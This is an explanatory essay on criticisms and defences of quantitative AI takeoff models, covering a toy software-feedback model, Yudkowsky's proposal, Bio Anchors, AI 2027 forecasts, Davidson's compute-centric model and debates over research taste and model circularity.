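# Criticisms and defences of quantitative models of AI takeoff

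## What a takeoff model is and what is disputed about it

In the study of artificial intelligence, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of research or work to far exceeding human ability. In 1965, before the term was in use, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a machine cleverer still, and that repeating this step would leave human intelligence far behind. Since 2013, researchers have tried to estimate how long this would take using equations, spreadsheets and simulations. A takeoff model is a set of equations describing how fast AI would improve once it does part of the work of improving AI.

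Modellers disagree on where takeoff begins and ends, so their estimates of its length are not directly comparable. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines takeoff as running from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate 100%, with tasks weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. Davidson calls the starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the transformation might already be under way. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines takeoff as running from an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

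The words "fast" and "slow" cause similar confusion. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only relative to a fast takeoff. Davidson's median estimate is about three years from 20% to 100%, though he belongs to the camp that used to call its own view slow takeoff. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared his estimate to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

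People who plan for advanced AI care about the length of takeoff because most of what they might do takes time. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could pass several during a ten-year takeoff but none during a ten-month one. Davidson adds in the longer *Takeoff speeds report* that a slow takeoff gives more warning, since clear evidence of danger is more likely to arrive while people can still respond. It also gives researchers more time to work on alignment (making AI systems act as their makers intend) using systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm. A fast takeoff leaves less time for the technology to spread, which raises the chance that one company or state gains a decisive advantage.

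Many proposals for governing AI count computer chips, or require safety tests for systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The research organisation Forethought points out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such thresholds would quickly go out of date if better software alone could make AI far more capable than humans on machines a company already owns.

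### The smallest takeoff model

Two equations are enough to show how the feedback works. Let S stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of computers can do with it. If S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI workers. Let R stand for cumulative research effort, all the work that anyone has ever put into improving that software. The first equation links the two:

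S = R^r

The exponent r, the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, a fourfold gain. If r is 0.5, the same doubling improves efficiency by about 41%.

While humans do the research, R grows as fast as companies can hire and fund people. Once AI does all of it, the amount of new effort each month depends on how many AI researchers the computers can run, which is proportional to S. With suitable units, that gives the second equation:

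dR/dt = S = R^r

Software now does the work of improving software. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much work the next doubling of software requires and how many AI researchers are available to do it. Each doubling of software doubles the number of researchers. If r is exactly 1, the next doubling also requires twice as much work as the last, so it takes the same time and software grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the required work less than doubles, so each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, the required work more than doubles, so each doubling takes longer.

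Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One researcher needs two months to write the two papers that double the software, after which the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months and then four researchers need four and a half, so progress continues but slows. If each doubling instead requires only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. The times shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are.

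Taken literally, that means infinite progress in eight months, which is a flaw in the equations. Forethought expects r to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table uses this formula to calculate the total time for ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

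| Returns to software research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 months |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 14 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 8 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | under 3 months |

Crossing r = 1 changes the model's near-term results less abruptly than discussions of it suggest. Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 turns slowing growth into accelerating growth, but it only cuts the time for a thousandfold gain by about half. Even at 0.7, where progress slows from the first month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. The difference matters more in the long run, because above 1 growth accelerates until something outside the equations stops it. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

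### The modeller's vocabulary

In the toy model, r is a parameter, a number that anyone can change without rewriting the equations. The larger models have many more. Astral Codex Ten counted sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones in Davidson's model.

A structural assumption is a choice about which equations link the quantities, and changing a parameter cannot undo it. The toy model makes several. It assumes that the curve S = R^r is smooth, so no value of r can make software improve suddenly because of a single new idea. Its second equation also leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. Suppose that experiments matter as much as researchers do, that the stock of computers is fixed, and that better software does not reduce the computing power experiments need. Research effort then grows with the square root of S, and the dividing line between slowing and accelerating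 progress moves from r = 1 to r = 2. A measured value of 1.5 would mean accelerating progress in the original model but slowing progress in the modified one.

In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reports adding to its model the time companies need to train new AI systems before software improvements take effect. This change lowered the model's estimated chance of very fast takeoffs.

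A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times with parameters drawn at random from chosen ranges, to get a spread of outcomes. If r is drawn evenly from between 0.5 and 2, about two thirds of the runs speed up, but only a quarter do if the range is 0.4 to 1.2. The percentages in this example depend entirely on the ranges, so they are not findings about AI. Davidson's simulation, with far more inputs, gave a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

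Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how far the result moves, as the table above does with r. It can show that most of a model's inputs barely affect the result. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an eight-parameter model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The forecast date depended far more on how steeply research gets harder and how quickly gains in capability turn into automated work than on the other six parameters.

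A backcast runs a model backwards to check it against what has already happened. The part of a takeoff model that produces the takeoff has the least history to test it on. In the toy model, researchers can roughly check the first equation by comparing past growth in effort with past gains in software. The second equation describes a world in which AI does all the research, and no past year looked like that, so they can't check it this way. METR also judged that testing its own model on earlier data was probably infeasible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

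### Timelines and takeoff

Six works come up repeatedly in the dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) proposed that people on all sides write down the returns they assume to investment in machine intelligence, but offered no working model. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecasts when transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, will arrive. Davidson's 2023 model forecasts how long AI will take to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, and when it will reach 100%. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, links AI investment, automation and economic growth. The AI 2027 timelines model, which Lifland and Jurkovic published in *Timelines Forecast* in April 2025, forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading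 AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Model replaced it in December 2025 and forecasts both the date of full coding automation and the time from then to superintelligence.

These models are used to estimate timelines, takeoff speed or both. A timeline is the date when a stated AI milestone arrives, and takeoff speed is how long it takes to get from one milestone to another. Cotra's report and the AI 2027 timelines model deal with dates, while Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model deal with both. GATE also simulates the whole course of automation, but Epoch AI warns users that the outputs depend on the chosen equations and parameter values and are not its own forecasts. METR describes its eight-parameter model as a timelines model only. The model has no separate term for research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, which drives much of the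 acceleration in the AI Futures Model after AI takes over coding.

Davidson notes that if the computation needed to train human-level AI is held fixed, a faster takeoff means a later arrival, because the weaker systems that come first do less to help with research. But across Davidson's simulations, runs in which human-level AI is easier to build tend to have both faster takeoffs and earlier arrival dates.

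Much of the detailed criticism concerns timelines, but some of it applies equally to takeoff. The AI 2027 timelines model, for example, did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research, as its builders later found. It treated a lasting doubling of research speed as a lasting doubling of the growth rate of software, as if progress never became harder. This left out the effect that r measures in the toy model. The error concerned the loop that drives every takeoff model.

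Other objections concern when takeoff starts. Many timelines forecasts extrapolate an AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR found that one disputed parameter governing how this trend bends could move the AI Futures Model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. This makes the start of takeoff hard to date, but has much less bearing on how long takeoff lasts, which depends more on research taste and on how fast ideas get harder to find. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, nevertheless trusts it less on takeoff than on timelines.

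Critics make four objections to both kinds of model. The first is that the models are circular, because modellers adjust the inputs until the output looks reasonable and so get back what they already believed. The second is that nobody can measure quantities such as r, or the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, with much accuracy, especially for a future period. The third is false precision, since giving a median year or a percentage implies more knowledge than anyone has. The fourth is that a smooth curve fitted to growing effort and computing power ignores the possibility of a sudden insight that makes the curve irrelevant. The main defence, which the AI Futures Project makes for its own model, is that an explicit model lets readers see why forecasters hold their views and change any guess they reject, which they cannot do with an unstated judgement.

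## The case for writing the model down

Yudkowsky made an early version of this defence in 2013. Economists had already written equations for sudden economic speed-ups, but almost nobody had tried to write them for Good's idea of a machine that designs a better machine. Instead, each side compared it to past events of its own choosing. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write its assumptions as a curve and state which past observations would refute that curve.

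### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky's curve describes returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor could split an atom and release more neutrons, and k was the average number that each one led to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out at once, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky thought the speed of an AI's growth would likewise depend on how quickly it could reinvest, and rewriting software takes much less time than building a chip factory.

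He sketched three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 and each equal step in performance needs exponentially more computing power, so an AI that reinvests its gains gets less back each time and soon stalls. Companies might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it achieves little, because earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

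In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy for many decades. AI gradually does more of the economy's thinking and growth speeds up, but no single system contributes more than a tiny share of progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky himself expected, k is far above 1 because an AI could use its discoveries to enlarge or redesign its own brain, which human inventors could never do. These futures correspond loosely to values of r below 1, close to 1 and well above 1 in the toy model.

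The historical evidence is mixed. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only steady gains in rating, which favours the fizzle. But better algorithms can add much more. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, scored about 500 rating points above IBM's Deep Blue on roughly a fifth of the computing power. Human evolution shows no sign that each improvement to the brain took ten times as long as the one before, which favours the explosion. The history of science seems to be evidence against it, since the number of papers grows exponentially and Yudkowsky doubted that the pace of change had grown at all.

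He argued that anyone could pick a favourite from this list, but that doing so was a mistake because all the observations are true at once. A good model should fit all of them. For chess, that means an equation in which playing strength depends on computing power and on the hours programmers have spent improving the algorithm. A trend line through past ratings doesn't separate the effects of the two.

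Yudkowsky's main example of a refutable curve concerned computer chips. In it, chip speeds double every 18 months while humans design the chips, and then the designers themselves start running on the chips. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and speeds reach infinity after 36 months. He didn't believe the number but used it to challenge sceptics, who would need a curve on which the difficulty of improving chips rises fast enough to prevent any such acceleration. He expected that a curve that steep would also imply, falsely, that human engineers could never have kept up exponential progress.

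The toy model shows that steady past progress is less one-sided evidence than Yudkowsky suggested. If research effort grows exponentially, software improves exponentially too, even when r is below 1, so steady progress could still be followed by a slowdown once AI takes over. The more useful evidence is whether progress outpaced effort. Yudkowsky had some evidence of this for chips, where computing power doubled in less time than Intel's spending on research and factories did. Writing the argument as equations turns a dispute about analogies into a question about two growth rates, which is the kind of result he hoped for.

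Hanson distrusted the whole approach. He preferred what psychologists call the outside view, predicting an event from the record of similar events rather than from the details of how it might happen. He counted four earlier jumps in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and estimated that after the next one the economy would double every week to every month. He also warned that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar subjects before applying them to the distant future.

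Yudkowsky replied with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists in the 1970s had relied on an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Yudkowsky argued that a trend that held while humans did the research might similarly break once AI did it. He added that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different set of similar events. But he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, which was much of Hanson's point.

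Yudkowsky proposed modelling takeoff in stages. Each side would first turn its own view into equations. Someone would then put the views into a common format, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations count against them. The last stage would be a single best estimate, though he thought it naive to expect everyone to trust it. He expected most of the benefit to come from people writing down their assumptions.

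He didn't expect a formal model to predict dates. His own median date for an intelligence explosion was 45 years earlier than his colleague Carl Shulman's, and he thought a model would mostly confirm that neither of them could know when it would happen. (He later attacked forecasts that derive dates from computing power.) He hoped for "a handful of yeses and nos" on questions such as whether progress would still be accelerating when AI reached human level. He also admitted that if a model's results pointed away from an intelligence explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

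### Intuition with and without a model

Lifland and Kokotajlo build models that produce dates. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long attack on one of them, the AI 2027 timelines model. Besides faulting its equations and code, titotal objected that physicists want a model to have a strong conceptual basis or a record of matching data before anyone makes decisions with it. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) that the future of AI is much less well understood than the things physicists model, and that the alternative to modelling is "vibes". They never asked anyone to trust the model completely, but they think vibes with a model are better than vibes alone.

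One reason defenders give for writing the model down is that a forecaster has too much to keep in mind. The date of full coding automation depends on chip production, investment, hiring, how much AI already helps with research, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project finds it hard to combine all of these without numbers, and reports that building models has shown its members which arguments deserve most attention. Kokotajlo gives an example from his own forecasting. In December 2025 his gut feeling was that AI would automate all coding within five years, and the model's dates were later than felt right to him. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later.

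The project's best guess is also that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. The project's own record is mixed. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, almost entirely from intuition and thinks his instincts have worked well. Lifland's version of the AI 2027 timelines model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He distrusted it enough to put his own median at 2030, and he later thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. This is a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but it doesn't show that the model improved on what Lifland would have said without one.

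Their other main argument is that people can't avoid forecasting. Lifland's example is law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career, so it is a worse investment if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, will arrive soon. One applicant might guess that there is a 10% chance of AGI before graduation and decide to go anyway. An applicant who refuses to guess and ignores AI as too speculative is acting as if AGI were far away. Someone who avoids all expensive commitments because the future is uncertain is acting as if AGI could be close.

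Lifland lists five ways to handle such a decision, from most to least explicit:

1. Use a quantitative model of when AGI will arrive.
2. Adjust the results of such a model by intuition.
3. Guess the probabilities directly, without a model.
4. Think about when AGI might arrive, without using numbers.
5. Don't think about it, and hope that it influences the decision anyway.

He mostly uses models and adjusts the results. He guesses directly when a decision doesn't justify the work of modelling or when he can't break the question into useful parts, and he goes without numbers mainly for quick decisions. He thinks that even considering a question without numbers is much better than not considering it. He sympathises with people who prefer direct guesses about AGI, but finds his recent models far better than his earlier estimates, which were closer to pure intuition.

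AI 2027 compares the exercise to wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Officers who have played a wargame are better prepared, though nobody expects it to predict how the war would go. This comparison suits the AI 2027 scenario better than the timelines model. A Taiwan wargame is useful even if it doesn't predict when an invasion might happen. The main output of a timelines model is a date, and a law school applicant who relies on that date needs it to be roughly right.

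The model also had little influence on the scenario's date. Lifland said in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late in the project, when changing the date would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast affected the spacing between milestones, but otherwise the forecasts were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning". Readers could still inspect that reasoning, although the model did more to explain a belief than to improve it.

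### What other people can do with a model

METR's eight-parameter model took about 15 hours to build and write up, which shows how little work is needed to give critics something specific to test. The model assumes that no research task can substitute for another. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly, human researchers still have to do the rest, and can put 1/(1 − f) times as much labour into each one. That is ten times as much with 90% of tasks automated, and a hundred times with 99%. A critic who thinks researchers would reorganise their work to avoid the slow tasks can replace the assumption that tasks can't substitute for one another and see how much the forecast changes.

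Models can also help researchers decide what to measure. The economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models how AI would affect research in any field, from cancer treatment to software design. The effect depends mainly on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at those tasks and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. Jones uses this result to propose measurements that would connect AI test scores to progress in particular fields.

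Another reason Lifland and Kokotajlo give for publishing is that a simulation makes predictions about the years before AGI. People can compare its values for time horizons and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers) with what happens. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead made this kind of comparison for the AI 2027 scenario and estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027.

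Early evidence of this kind is much less informative about takeoff. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected almost no such evidence about takeoff speed during the following year. He thought disputes about which equations to use mattered more for now than better measurements of the parameters.

### Research taste

A model can still help before the evidence arrives by exposing a crux, which is a question where agreeing on the answer would shrink or end two people's wider disagreement. The AI Futures Model exposes a crux about takeoff that happens without extra computing power.

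Suppose AI has taken over all the research at a leading company and the company gets no new computers. Writing code faster soon stops helping, because the computers can run only so many experiments. Progress then depends on research taste, which determines how much the AI learns from each experiment. Better taste leads to better software, which in turn improves the AI's taste, but each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas.

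Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research taste improves and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the value of an average experiment grows by a factor of 2^m each time effective compute doubles, and each doubling of software takes 2^β times as much research effort as the last, then each doubling of software takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the last. Progress therefore speeds up when m is greater than β.

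For example, suppose β is 1, so each doubling of software takes twice as much effort as the one before. If each doubling also makes experiments twice as valuable, the next doubling takes the same time. If it makes them only 1.5 times as valuable, the next doubling takes a third longer, and if it makes them 2.5 times as valuable, the next takes a fifth less time. In the toy model, m is 1, because doubling the software doubled the number of researchers, and β is 1/r.

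With Lifland's parameters, if only improvements in research taste are counted, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last in the December 2025 model's median case. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In the median case of the takeoff model published with AI 2027, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The project attributes most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. These figures leave out new computers, which make takeoff faster in the full simulations.

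People who expect a fast takeoff tend to think that research taste has a lot of room to improve. In an online comment titled *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, one of them estimated that the best human researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, although their brains, genes and experience are nearly the same. If such small differences matter so much, human brains are probably far from the limit. Another researcher replied that this might make the returns to better software somewhat higher, but had no firm view on how much. The argument is stronger on how far taste could rise than on how fast, which is the key question.

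The model's builders disagree about this rate too. In August 2026, Lifland set the parameter for how quickly taste rises with effective compute at 2.3, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3. Lifland had raised his from 2.1 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgements that have checkable answers.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgements that are harder to check. They asked AI models which of several AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the weakest did no better than chance. Baig et al. estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. Both tests measure AI's taste at one moment, but resolving the crux requires repeated measurements as effective compute grows. The benchmark also rewards agreement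 with researchers' preferences, and the proposals they prefer may not be the experiments that would teach the most.

Other people disagree about β. Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument implies that improvements to intelligence don't get much harder to find. Someone who gives more weight to the growing number of scientists needed to sustain the same rate of discovery would choose a higher value. Some modellers would set up the question differently. Davidson and Houlden estimate software returns from how quickly the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls, and convert improvements into a larger number of AI workers. Agreement on research taste would not settle a dispute with someone who thinks the number of AI workers is the better measure.

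### Acting on a flawed model

Corrections later moved the AI 2027 timelines model's median by more than two years, and titotal's strongest complaint was that people had already made life decisions because of the model. In the online discussion that followed, one critic rejected the idea that a poor model is better than none. The critic cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecast that Soviet output would overtake that of the United States, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 economics paper that European politicians used to justify austerity. The paper's results became much less convincing after other researchers found a spreadsheet error.

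Openness helped with the debt paper because others could repeat the calculation and see that an average left out several countries, but they did so only after governments had used the result. Openness would not have helped much with Samuelson's forecast, which wrongly assumed that Soviet growth would last. Readers could see that assumption, but many still had reason to trust a leading economist. A published takeoff model has the same weakness, since specialists can examine its assumptions but most people who hear its predicted date never will.

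A defender replied that intuition is also a kind of model and deserves no special trust. This is true but doesn't answer the critic, who was comparing formal calculations with ordinary judgement. Another participant suggested consulting many models, including some in which AI progress slows or stops, and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight.

Titotal advised looking for plans "robust to extreme uncertainty in how AI actually goes" and avoiding actions that would badly backfire if a forecast were wrong. He offered no forecast of his own, because he thought turning vague beliefs into dates would make people overconfident. Lifland generally agrees with the advice but finds it hard to apply without numbers. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years is extremely uncertain, but gives it only a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten. Someone who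 gives a little weight to the AI company executives who expect it within a few years may be just as uncertain, but has far more reason to prepare now.

A writer who works on AI governance doubted that any policy plan is robust to different AGI timelines, because what is politically possible over two to five years is very different from what is possible over two to five decades. A person who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics or work with the current administration. One who expects it in thirty years might do better to spend a decade gaining expertise in industry or a federal agency. A compromise could be a poor choice on either timeline, and doing nothing is also a bet on one of them.

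The same writer acknowledged that false alarms could do more harm in policy than reacting too late, because people who warn of AGI too early may lose credibility. Weighing these harms requires some probability that AGI will come soon, which is a good reason to give numbers. It is a weaker reason to build simulations, because a rough guess might be enough to choose between the two careers.

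## The case that a model returns the assumptions put into it

A simulation is worth building only if its result contains more than the guesses that went into it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has argued that some of the best-known AI forecasts fail this test. In nostalgebraist's view, anyone who estimates something complex and poorly understood is making an argument, whether they know it or not. If the conclusion follows from one or two assumptions, adding detail mainly makes those assumptions harder to find, though a forecaster who thinks of the work as calculation expects it to bring the answer closer to the truth.

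Detail helps with some problems. Someone can estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States by combining five guesses, such as how often people buy cars and how many sales staff a dealership employs. If each guess is wrong by about a factor of two, some of the errors cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. This works because everyone knows roughly how car sales keep dealerships in business. If a formula leaves out something decisive, better guesses for the quantities it contains won't fix it.

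### Cotra's report and Moore's law

Cotra's report, usually known as Bio Anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and how quickly developers are gaining access to more, then derives a date from the two. She based the requirement on comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. The largest comparison is with all the animal brains in evolutionary history, which she estimated had performed about 10^41 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), nearly all of it in nematode worms. A weighted average of the comparisons gave a median date in the 2050s.

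Nostalgebraist complained that, for all its biology, the forecast depended on one assumption, that Moore's law (the long trend of computing getting exponentially cheaper) would continue. If it does, developers will eventually have enough computation for almost any method of building AI, even an absurd one like re-running the evolution of animal life. Readers who accept the assumption hardly need the biology to conclude that AI will come, and the biology gives other readers little reason to believe the dates.

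Scott Alexander answered this criticism in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He compared assuming that Moore's law will continue to assuming that no meteor will hit the Earth before AI arrives. Every forecast has background conditions like these, and given them, the calculation still gives a useful estimate of when AI will arrive.

He is right about the date, because "computing will keep getting cheaper" doesn't by itself imply the 2050s rather than the 2030s or the 2090s. But the meteor is a poor comparison. Nobody argues about the meteor, whereas in 2020 many informed people doubted that chips could keep improving for another thirty years. A forecaster can leave a condition in the background if nobody disputes it, but should state a disputed condition first if the conclusion depends on it.

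The forecast also depends far more on the assumed growth rate of computation than on the choice of biological comparison, such as a brain or a worm, although the report gives biology a lot of space. Alexander describes the forecast as crossing about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. That takes about 25 years if the computation available to developers, adjusted for better software, grows threefold a year, and 12 years if it grows tenfold. Cutting the requirement to a tenth, which would be a big change in the biological estimate, saves only about two years at the slower rate and one at the faster.

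This result is useful, and it also supports nostalgebraist's more general point. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress, meaning how fast better software reduces the computation needed for a given result, than on any of the other three main parts of her model. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can improve directly on a narrow test but not yet on a system nobody has built. Nostalgebraist praised her openness but thought she had spent her time on the wrong things. Her figure for algorithmic progress later proved much too low, and Alexander concedes that nostalgebraist was "spiritually correct" that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two rough guesses.

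Alexander defends the biological comparisons by pointing out that the extreme ones roughly cancel, so dropping everything except the human brain barely changes the answer. One critic compares this to a government economist whose 2.5% growth forecast includes some chance of the Second Coming ending all work and some chance of aliens sharing their technology. The prime minister would not be reassured to hear that these cancelled out, and would wonder how the economist had arrived at the rest. The critic has a point about judgement, since someone who considers nematodes relevant to the cost of AI may have chosen the other comparisons badly too. But the forecast date for AI is much less sensitive to those comparisons than the economist's forecast is to aliens, because even a hundredfold error in the estimated computing requirement moves the date by only a few years.

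Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, defended the report on other grounds. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, he accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting limits. The evolution comparison can serve as a ceiling, on the reasoning that AI shouldn't need more computation than evolution did. But a ceiling on computation gives a latest date only if computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough to reach it, so this defence depends on Moore's law more than a central estimate does.

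Assumptions can also enter a model because its builder already has an answer in mind. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested that social pressure might have settled Cotra's date in advance, without any intent to deceive. If she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter noted that Cotra later shortened her forecast while opinion around her was shifting, and that she attributed the change mostly to thinking and conversation rather than new events. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose the figure, because almost nobody else had tried to measure algorithmic progress. The commenter answered that a reasonable version of the model could still have produced an earlier date, since Cotra's later revision listed about five changes, none of which simply raised that figure.

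The commenter admitted that this suspicion is hard to refute, which also makes it weak evidence. People who revise their forecasts for the same good reasons will often move in the same direction.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

Nostalgebraist made a similar charge against AI 2027, arguing that its models give someone who doesn't already expect AI to start rapidly improving itself within a few years no reason to start expecting it. Nostalgebraist also worried that some readers would see the pages of numbers, feel unable to argue with serious research, and believe a document that wasn't really written to convince them.

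In a reply to nostalgebraist that he later made public, Lifland agreed that the team hadn't put much effort into answering sceptics in detail, and he sympathised with the worry about impressionable readers. But he denied that the model assumed a software-driven intelligence explosion. Many of the simulations contain no such explosion, and at the 90th percentile superintelligence arrives after 2100. Readers who think an explosion unlikely can enter their own values and get a probability below half.

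This shows that the explosion isn't built into the equations, though it could still come entirely from the chosen values. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* examines the values in AI 2027's takeoff forecast. The forecasters estimated that human researchers would take well over a century to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence without AI's help. They then divided the time for each stage by an assumed speedup from AI: 5 times at the superhuman coder stage, 25 times once AI matches the best human researchers, 250 times with a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 times with superintelligence. A century of work takes twenty years at 5 times the speed, four years at 25 times and about five months at 250 times.

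Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, any part of a job that can't go faster limits the speed of the whole job. A 250-fold research speedup therefore assumes that less than 0.4% of the original work still takes as long as before. Someone who expects experiments or training runs to take up more than that will reject the short takeoff, and the calculation gives them no reason to change their mind. When a critic called the takeoff forecast guesswork, a member of the AI 2027 team agreed. The same critic thought the conclusions should carry little weight but praised the work for being forthright.

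The shape of one curve plays a similar role in the AI 2027 timelines model. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated the time horizon from 15 minutes to estimate when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. They gave about 40% probability each to an exponential curve, on which every doubling takes the same time, and a superexponential one, on which each doubling takes less time than the last.

A simplified example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the horizon has to reach ten working years, which is about sixteen doublings, and the first doubling takes five months. This takes almost seven years on the exponential curve, but about three and a half if each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. If AI could manage only 15-second tasks at the start, it would need six more doublings. These would add two and a half years on the exponential curve but only four months on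 the curve with shrinking doubling times, which reaches an infinite time horizon after 50 months wherever it starts.

If changing the starting ability by a factor of sixty barely moves the date, the date depends mostly on the choice of growth curve. This is the kind of hidden dependence nostalgebraist described. Lifland and Jurkovic did give reasons for thinking the growth might be superexponential, and judging the forecast mostly means judging those reasons.

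### The automation curve in Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model has many more parts. Money and researchers improve chips and software, subject to diminishing returns and the time it takes to build factories. Chips and software together determine effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. The model sets how much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do each share of cognitive tasks. When a developer's training run reaches that amount, AI takes over those tasks and the people who did them immediately move to the remaining ones. AI then speeds up research, and when it can do 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spend much more.

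Davidson's best guess, in line with Cotra's report, is that automating all cognitive tasks would take a training run of 10^36 FLOP. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio of this requirement to the one for automating 20% of those tasks. His best guess for the gap is 10^4, which puts the 20% requirement at 10^32 FLOP.

Users can set both numbers, but one critic had to read the code to find out how the model fills in the rest of the curve. It takes the seventh root of the gap, which the code calls "unit", and divides the full requirement by powers of it. If T is the full requirement and G is the gap, each share of tasks requires

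T / G^(k/7)

where k is 0 for all tasks, 4 for 50%, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10%, 9.5 for 5% and 10.5 for the very easiest tasks. The model draws straight lines between these points on a logarithmic scale.

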